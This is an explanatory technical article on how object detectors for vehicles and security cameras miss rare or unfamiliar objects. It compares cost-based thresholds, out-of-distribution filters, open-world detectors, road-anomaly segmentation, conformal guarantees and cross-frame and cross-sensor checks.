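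The number of vehicles in a recall includes every vehicle running the faulty software, so it does not measure how often the error occurred. Waymo's February 2024 recall covered 444 vehicles, but only two had hit the truck. A company with a bigger fleet will recall more vehicles for the same fault, and a company that reports problems promptly may have more recalls than one that does not.

These cases also don't show whether the systems do better or worse than people. A fair comparison for Gun Detect would need counts of the guns missed and the harmless objects reported by guards watching the same cameras. No guard could watch 7,000 screens, so a realistic alternative might be no monitoring at all, or a metal detector at the door. People also report guns that turn out to be something else, but nobody has counted how often that happens per person seen at Baltimore County's schools. For vehicles,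 the comparison would require crash rates for human drivers on the same kinds of roads, in the same weather and at the same times of day. The single death in Tempe is not enough for that comparison, even though it can be explained almost second by second from the vehicle's records.

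## Can a running system notice or prevent these errors?

Omnilert considers a missed gun worse than any false alarm. Before the system runs, an operator can apply a preference like this by calculating the detection threshold from the harm each error would cause.

### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a box has a calibrated probability p of being correct, a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F. Leaving the box out costs p × M on average, and reporting it costs (1 − p) × F. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

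p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. By the same formula, the common threshold of 0.5 is right only if both errors are equally harmful, and 0.3 only if a miss is 2.3 times as harmful. The drawback of a threshold of 0.01 is that about 99 of every 100 boxes scored just above it are wrong.

The rule needs accurate scores near the threshold, but scores for rare classes are often inaccurate there. Suppose the detector at the crossing gives half-hidden wheelchair users a score of 0.005, although 5% of such boxes are correct. If the penalty is 99 for a miss and 1 for a false report, leaving out a box carries an average penalty of 4.95, and reporting it carries 0.95. The detector still leaves these boxes out because their score is below the threshold of 0.01. If shopping trolleys get a score of 0.02 for "wheelchair user" and only 0.1% of those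 boxes are correct, the detector makes the opposite mistake and reports them all.

Checking such low scores takes a lot of data. If 3 out of 300 boxes scored 0.01 are correct, the true share could be from 0.2% to 2.9%, and which decision is better depends on where in that range it falls. Narrowing the range to between 0.8% and 1.2% takes about 10,000 boxes. About 100 of those would be on real wheelchair users, as many wheelchair users as the whole training set contains.

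Moving a system to a new place also changes the probability that each score represents. If the system learned its scores at the crossing, a score of 0.01 corresponds to a true probability of 20% at the hospital entrance, where there is one wheelchair user for every four pedestrians. A threshold of 0.01 would discard people whom the system should report under the cost rule.

Even a perfect threshold can only keep or discard boxes the detector has produced. It cannot add a missing box or correct a wrong label, and these made up most of the errors that Luo and colleagues found for the road-damage class "cz".

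### How filters recognise unfamiliar detections

When an out-of-distribution (OoD) filter rejects a detection as unfamiliar, the software can discard the detection or pass it on as "unknown". Filters differ mainly in how they define "familiar".

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, build the definition into the detector's training:

1. Collect the feature vectors of labelled objects and fit a bell-shaped cloud (a Gaussian distribution) to each class. Each cloud has its own centre, but all share the same spread.
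2. Draw random points from the thin outer edge of each cloud. These "virtual outliers" stand in for unknown objects, so training needs no pictures of them.
3. Compute the energy of each real object and each outlier, E = −log Σ w_k · e^(f_k), where f_k is the logit for class k and w_k a learned weight.
4. Train the detector, together with a small extra branch, to separate the two groups by energy.

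Energy is low when at least one class has a high logit. With equal weights of 1, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give an energy of −4.2, while logits of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give −1.4. An ordinary detector can assign the first set of logits to a delivery robot, and the resulting low energy makes the robot look like a known object. Training on outliers is meant to prevent this error by raising the energy of anything outside the clouds of known classes.

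*SAFE*, by Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, leaves the detector unchanged. For each box, the software takes the matching region from four layers of the network, condenses each region into a list of numbers and joins the lists. A small second network turns the combined list into a score between 0 and 1. Wilson and colleagues chose layers that tend to preserve differences between inputs and to react unusually strongly to unfamiliar ones.

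The second network also has to learn without real unknown objects. Its training examples are objects from ordinary training images and the same objects after a slight change:

changed image = image + ε · sign(slope of the detector's loss)

The change moves every pixel a small step ε in the direction that most harms the detector. The second network learns to tell the features of clean objects from those of altered ones. This assumes that unknown objects disturb those layers in a similar way.

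Box monitors are simpler. The "box" is a range of values inside the network, not the box around an object. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes the basic version, which records the lowest and highest value of every neuron in one layer over the training data and flags any input that takes at least one neuron outside its range. The method assumes nothing about how the values are distributed, and by construction it never flags a training example. *Outside the Box* (2019) is an early paper on this approach.

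One box for all the data is too loose. Suppose neuron A ranges from 0 to 2 for pedestrians and from 8 to 10 for cars, and neuron B does the reverse. A single box covers 0 to 10 for both neurons, so it accepts an object with values of 5 and 5, which resembles neither class. Some developers therefore sort the training data into clusters and give each cluster its own box.

Tight boxes, by contrast, can flag too many ordinary objects. If a layer has 500 neurons and each has a 0.1% chance of leaving its range on an ordinary new object, independently of the others, the monitor flags 39% of ordinary objects. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses the boxes to compute a distance-based score instead of a yes-or-no answer, which lets a developer choose the cut-off.

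The table compares four filters on Faster R-CNN, using FPR95 figures that Wilson and colleagues compiled. A lower FPR95 means that fewer false detections get past the filter.

| Filter | VOC detector, OpenImages | VOC detector, COCO | BDD detector, OpenImages | BDD detector, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, ordinary training | 58.7% | 56.9% | 55.0% | 60.1% |
| KNN | 55.7% | 54.5% | 44.5% | 47.3% |
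| VOS | 51.3% | 47.5% | 35.5% | 44.3% |
| SAFE | 20.1% | 47.4% | 16.0% | 32.6% |

SAFE's advantage over VOS depends heavily on the test images. With the detector trained on PASCAL VOC, SAFE let through fewer than half as many false detections as VOS on OpenImages, but nearly the same number on COCO. On COCO, SAFE also ranked unknown objects above known ones less reliably, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.89 for VOS. In two of Wilson and colleagues' examples, the detector labelled an aeroplane "truck" or "car" and SAFE did not flag the error, probably because aeroplanes share features with vehicles.

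These tests use the older image sets in which Wu and colleagues found listed objects among the "unknown" ones, so the absolute figures are unreliable. When Wu and colleagues compared a box monitor with KNN on a YOLO detector, the two performed about equally well. Their KNN filter added 0.3 milliseconds of computing time, too little to be an obstacle, and 4 megabytes of memory.

### What a filter never receives

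All of these filters score boxes that the detector has returned, so if the detector treats a fallen tree as background, they have no box to score.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found in *FindMeIfYouCan* that a Faster R-CNN trained on the BDD-100K driving images returned no detections in 59% of the OpenImages test photographs. The published FPR95 for that combination therefore describes only about 40% of the photographs. Training with VOS reduced the share without detections only to 54%.

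Montoya and colleagues then manually removed images that contained listed objects, sorted the rest by similarity to the training classes, and counted how many labelled unknown objects the systems found and flagged as unknown. On average, the systems found about 14% of objects that resembled the training classes, such as foxes and zebras for a detector trained on dogs and horses. In the least similar group, they found between 3% and 9%, depending on the type of filter. FPR95 did not clearly differ between the groups.

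The similar objects were also the most likely to receive a known label. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that detectors draw boxes around unlisted objects because they share features with listed ones. Recall was low partly because the detectors used the thresholds that worked best for listed objects. Lower thresholds would give the filters more boxes, including more false ones.

### Fewer false labels or fewer hidden obstacles

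Wu and colleagues fine-tuned detectors to treat look-alikes as background, and false labels on unlisted objects fell sharply. Their test counts every box on an unlisted object as an error, so if horses are unlisted, a detector that returns nothing for a horse in the road is scored as correct.

Suppose 100 horses wander onto a road. The original detector labels 60 "pedestrian" and misses 40, while the fine-tuned detector labels 15 "pedestrian" and misses 85. By Wu and colleagues' measure, errors have fallen by 75%. But a car that brakes for pedestrians would now brake for 15 horses instead of 60, unless another part of the system detects the rest. These numbers are invented, but the drop in detections follows from the training, which teaches the detector to give such regions low scores. In the real test on look-alikes, the average confidence of the remaining boxes also fell, from 0.46 to 0.29.

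Whether this is an improvement depends on what the output controls. A crossing light that stays green longer for a delivery robot wastes time, so its detector should treat the robot as background. A car has to avoid the robot however it is labeled, and mislabeling it as a pedestrian is much less harmful than reporting an empty road.

A filter leaves more options than fine-tuning. When a filter rejects the label "pedestrian", the bounding box still exists, and the software can pass it on as an unknown object for the car to avoid. If fine-tuning has removed the box, later software has nothing to pass on. A developer who wants accurate labels without losing obstacles therefore needs an output for objects the system can locate but not identify.

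### Detectors with an "unknown" class

Open-world detectors return boxes for listed classes and also boxes labelled "unknown". Developers can later name the objects in the unknown boxes and add them to the list. *DualMem* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the unknown boxes of three such detectors, PROB, OW-DETR and HypOW, on everyday photographs. The results cover the three stages of the test that included unknown objects.

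| What the "unknown" box was on | Share of unknown boxes |
|---|---|
| An object of a class not yet on the list | 2–10% |
| Background | 46–67% |
| An object of a listed class | 17–27% |
| Unclear, because the overlap was partial | 12–22% |

Annotators did not label everything in these photographs, so some "background" boxes may contain real objects, such as a kerbstone or a bin. Even so, a car that braked for every unknown box would usually brake unnecessarily.

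The detectors already compute much of the information needed to tell unknown objects from background. Each detector gives each box a single objectness score, and PROB's score was higher for a real unknown object than for background only 64% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the 256 numbers from which PROB computes that score ranked the object higher 91% of the time. For the other two detectors, the scores were barely better than guessing, at 52% and 53%, while classifiers trained on the richer features reached 86% and 88%.

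Xiao and colleagues' filter checks unknown boxes without using the objectness number. It crops the image around each box, converts the crop into features with a separate model, and compares them with two stored collections, one of real unknown objects and one of background. It removes boxes that are much closer to the background collection. With a cut-off meant to lose at most 10% of the real objects, it removed 45% to 66% of the background boxes per image, and recall of unknown objects fell by no more than 3.4 percentage points.

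The stored collection of real objects comes from labelled examples of the classes the detector is not supposed to know yet. That suits a city that expects delivery robots and has photographs of some, but it is weaker evidence of how the filter would treat a fallen tree that nobody anticipated. If the filter removed 59% of PROB's background boxes and nothing else, real unknown objects would still make up only about one in eight of the remaining boxes.

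### Unusual pixels on the road

Road-anomaly segmentation drops the box and gives every pixel, or every small patch, a score for how poorly the known classes explain it. PixOOD is one such method. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe its score as

anomaly score = 1 − the best match among all known classes

The match for each class depends on the class's logit and the distance to the nearest stored example of that class. Under this rule, an unlisted object can stand out even if no one has drawn a box around it, which removes the filters' main limitation.

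Published scores for this task look strong. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an average precision of 92.8% on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan (SMIYC), a standard benchmark. With the cut-off set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, the method falsely flags 2.9% of normal ones.

Per-pixel scores favour large objects. If a cow covers 50,000 pixels and a bottle 500, a method that finds only the cow has found 99% of the anomalous pixels but half of the objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) also reports object-level scores for its own method on two SMIYC tracks, ranging from 49% to 73%. The two methods differ, so only part of the gap between their scores is due to the change of measure.

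The choice of pixels to count matters even more. Driving benchmarks usually count only the road and pavement, ignoring the sky, buildings and vegetation. De Martino and colleagues tested a small version of PixOOD on LostAndFound, a set of images with small obstacles on roads. Its average precision was 87.5% when they counted only the road and pavement, but 0.2% when they counted the full frame. On the full frame, catching 95% of the anomalous pixels also meant flagging 70% of the normal ones.

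A car can ignore anomalies in the sky, so the full-frame figure overstates the danger. But the benchmark takes the outline of the road from human labels, while a car has to find the road itself. If the car's road model excludes the area around an obstacle because it doesn't look like road, a search restricted to the road will miss the obstacle.

de Martino and colleagues also made PixOOD fast enough for a vehicle, with up to 75 frames per second on a small onboard computer. They started from 4.3 frames per second on images 640 pixels wide. The accuracy figures come from images 2,048 pixels wide, in which an obstacle covers about ten times as many pixels.

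Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe* (unrelated to SAFE), claim the best results so far on SMIYC's obstacle track and on OoDIS, which tests whether a method separates individual unknown objects. SAFe estimates how likely the features z of each patch are under every known class y and adds up the results:

P(z) = Σ P(z | y) × P(y)

Low totals indicate anomalies. SAM 3 then divides the image into segments, and SAFe averages the scores within each segment, so that an obstacle gets one score instead of a mix of different scores.

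Because P(y) is the class's share of the training data, this formula can make rare listed classes look anomalous. A typical patch of a class with a 0.1% share and a likelihood of 1 gets a total of 0.001. An odd patch of road, with a 40% share and a likelihood of 0.01, gets 0.004 and so looks more normal. This error is fairly harmless for a car, since an anomaly is still something to avoid.

SAFe's last step could do more harm. To remove false alarms, it prompts SAM 3 with "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky" and gives everything SAM 3 outlines the lowest anomaly score in the image. If SAM 3 outlines a flat piece of debris as part of the road, the debris disappears from the output. Delić and colleagues report that this clean-up also improves other methods, so it helps on average. But it involves the same trade-off as training on look-alikes.

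### Occupied space without a class

Another design, class-free occupancy, divides the space around a vehicle into small cubes and estimates whether each one is filled. The car can then avoid the cubes filled by a delivery robot or a fallen tree without identifying the object.

How well an occupancy estimate covers rare objects depends on its source. A laser scanner measures distances, so an unfamiliar shape still returns points, although thin, dark, transparent or very low objects may return few. A network that estimates occupancy from camera images learns from examples, so, like a detector, it can fail on unfamiliar shapes.

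Average scores hide such failures here too. With cubes 40 centimetres wide, a delivery robot might fill 8 of the 20,000 occupied cubes in a scene, so missing the robot entirely would lower the share of occupied cubes found by only 0.04 percentage points. These scores also can't be compared with those for road anomalies, because they cover all filled space, while the anomaly scores cover only unusual pixels. A useful comparison would test both systems on the same unlisted objects and count how many each one finds and how many false alarms it raises per kilometre.

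### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a cut-off that comes with a guarantee, whatever the model. To limit missed wheelchair users to 10%, a developer takes n labelled wheelchair users that were not used in training and records the score of the best matching box for each. The threshold is the k-th lowest of these scores, where

k = 10% × (n + 1), rounded down

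With 99 people, k is 10. If the next wheelchair user comes from the same source as the 99, that person's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is 10 in 100.

The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure. For one set of 99 people, the true miss rate will usually be between 5% and 17%. If the detector draws no box for 20% of wheelchair users, no threshold can reduce misses to 10%.

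A guarantee for all objects together says almost nothing about a rare class. Wheelchair users make up 100 of the crossing's 100,000 objects, so a detector could miss every one of them and still satisfy a guarantee of 99% recall. The developer needs a separate guarantee for each class, and therefore enough examples of each. With n examples, the lowest miss rate that the method can guarantee without keeping every box is 1/(n + 1):

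| Labelled examples of the class | Lowest miss rate it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

The first row is close to a typical rare class in the LVIS validation images. At these minimum numbers, the threshold is the lowest score in the sample. If one of the 99 people was mostly hidden and scored 0.02, the threshold is 0.02, and the operator has to accept all the false alarms that score above it.

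The argument also depends on new objects resembling the calibration examples, as if they had all been shuffled together. Fog breaks this assumption. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and fog halves every score. Every wheelchair user who would have scored below 0.60 in clear weather now falls below the threshold, so the share of wheelchair users below it could rise from 10% to 45%.

A change in class frequencies breaks the joint guarantee across all classes but leaves the separate guarantees for each class intact, provided each class looks the same as before. Suppose a detector misses 60% of wheelchair users and 5% of pedestrians. If 100 of 10,000 people use wheelchairs, it misses 5.6% of people overall, which is within a 10% limit. At an entrance where half of the people use wheelchairs, it misses 32.5%.

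Xiao and colleagues chose their filter's cut-off from a ranking of labelled examples, aiming to suppress at most 10% of real unknown objects. On new images, the filter stayed within this limit for PROB and OW-DETR but exceeded it for HypOW. They warn that this can happen when the calibration and test data differ, and suggest a stricter limit as a precaution.

### Checks over time

A running system can notice a missed object by looking for contradictions between frames. If it detects a wheelchair user in one frame but not in the next, for example, the person has probably not left the street. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) proposes two runtime checks. The first compares detections with the characteristics of objects in existing datasets, which could flag a "pedestrian" four metres tall. The second links objects across frames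 with looser rules about class labels, so that a change of label doesn't break the link.

Linking detections across frames even when their labels differ would have addressed one of the failures in Tempe, where Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions when her label changed. It doesn't help when an object isn't detected in any frame.

Suppose 100 wheelchair users each stay in view for ten frames and the detector misses 100 of the 1,000 appearances. If it misses each person once, at a random moment, about 80 of the misses fall between two detections and leave a visible gap. If it misses ten people in all ten frames, a check for gaps finds nothing. Recall per frame is 90% in both cases. Rare objects are more likely to produce the second pattern, because an unusual wheelchair looks unusual in every frame.

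### Checks across sensors

A second sensor can detect an object that the first one never picks up. How much it helps depends on how the system combines the two sensors and whether they fail together. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss 10% of people independently, a system that reacts when either sensor detects someone will miss 1% of people, and a system that reacts only when both do will miss 19%. Requiring both sensors reduces false alarms, however. If each has an independent 1% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is 0.01% when the system requires both and about 2% when it reacts to either.

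If both sensors miss a share p of people and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

When p = 10%, both miss 1% of people if ρ is 0, 5.5% if it is 0.5, and 10% if it is 1. A moderate correlation therefore removes about half of the benefit of using both.

Thick smoke or fog can make camera and laser scanner errors more correlated by weakening both sensors at once. Shared training data can do the same in clear weather. If annotators left wheelchairs out of the labels, a camera model and a laser model trained on those labels both learn to treat wheelchairs as background, even though both sensors recorded them.

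The nuScenes results that Ma and colleagues cite are consistent with this, since a detector that combined camera and laser data still did far worse on rare classes than on common ones. The figures don't separate the two sensors, so they can't show how often both missed the same object, but they do show that adding a second sensor doesn't solve the problem by itself. A check that uses the laser's raw distances to look for anything standing above the road surface would be more independent of the camera model, because it needs no class labels. It could detect an unlabelled wheelchair as an obstacle, but it couldn't identify it as a wheelchair, which a crossing light would need in order to stay green for longer.
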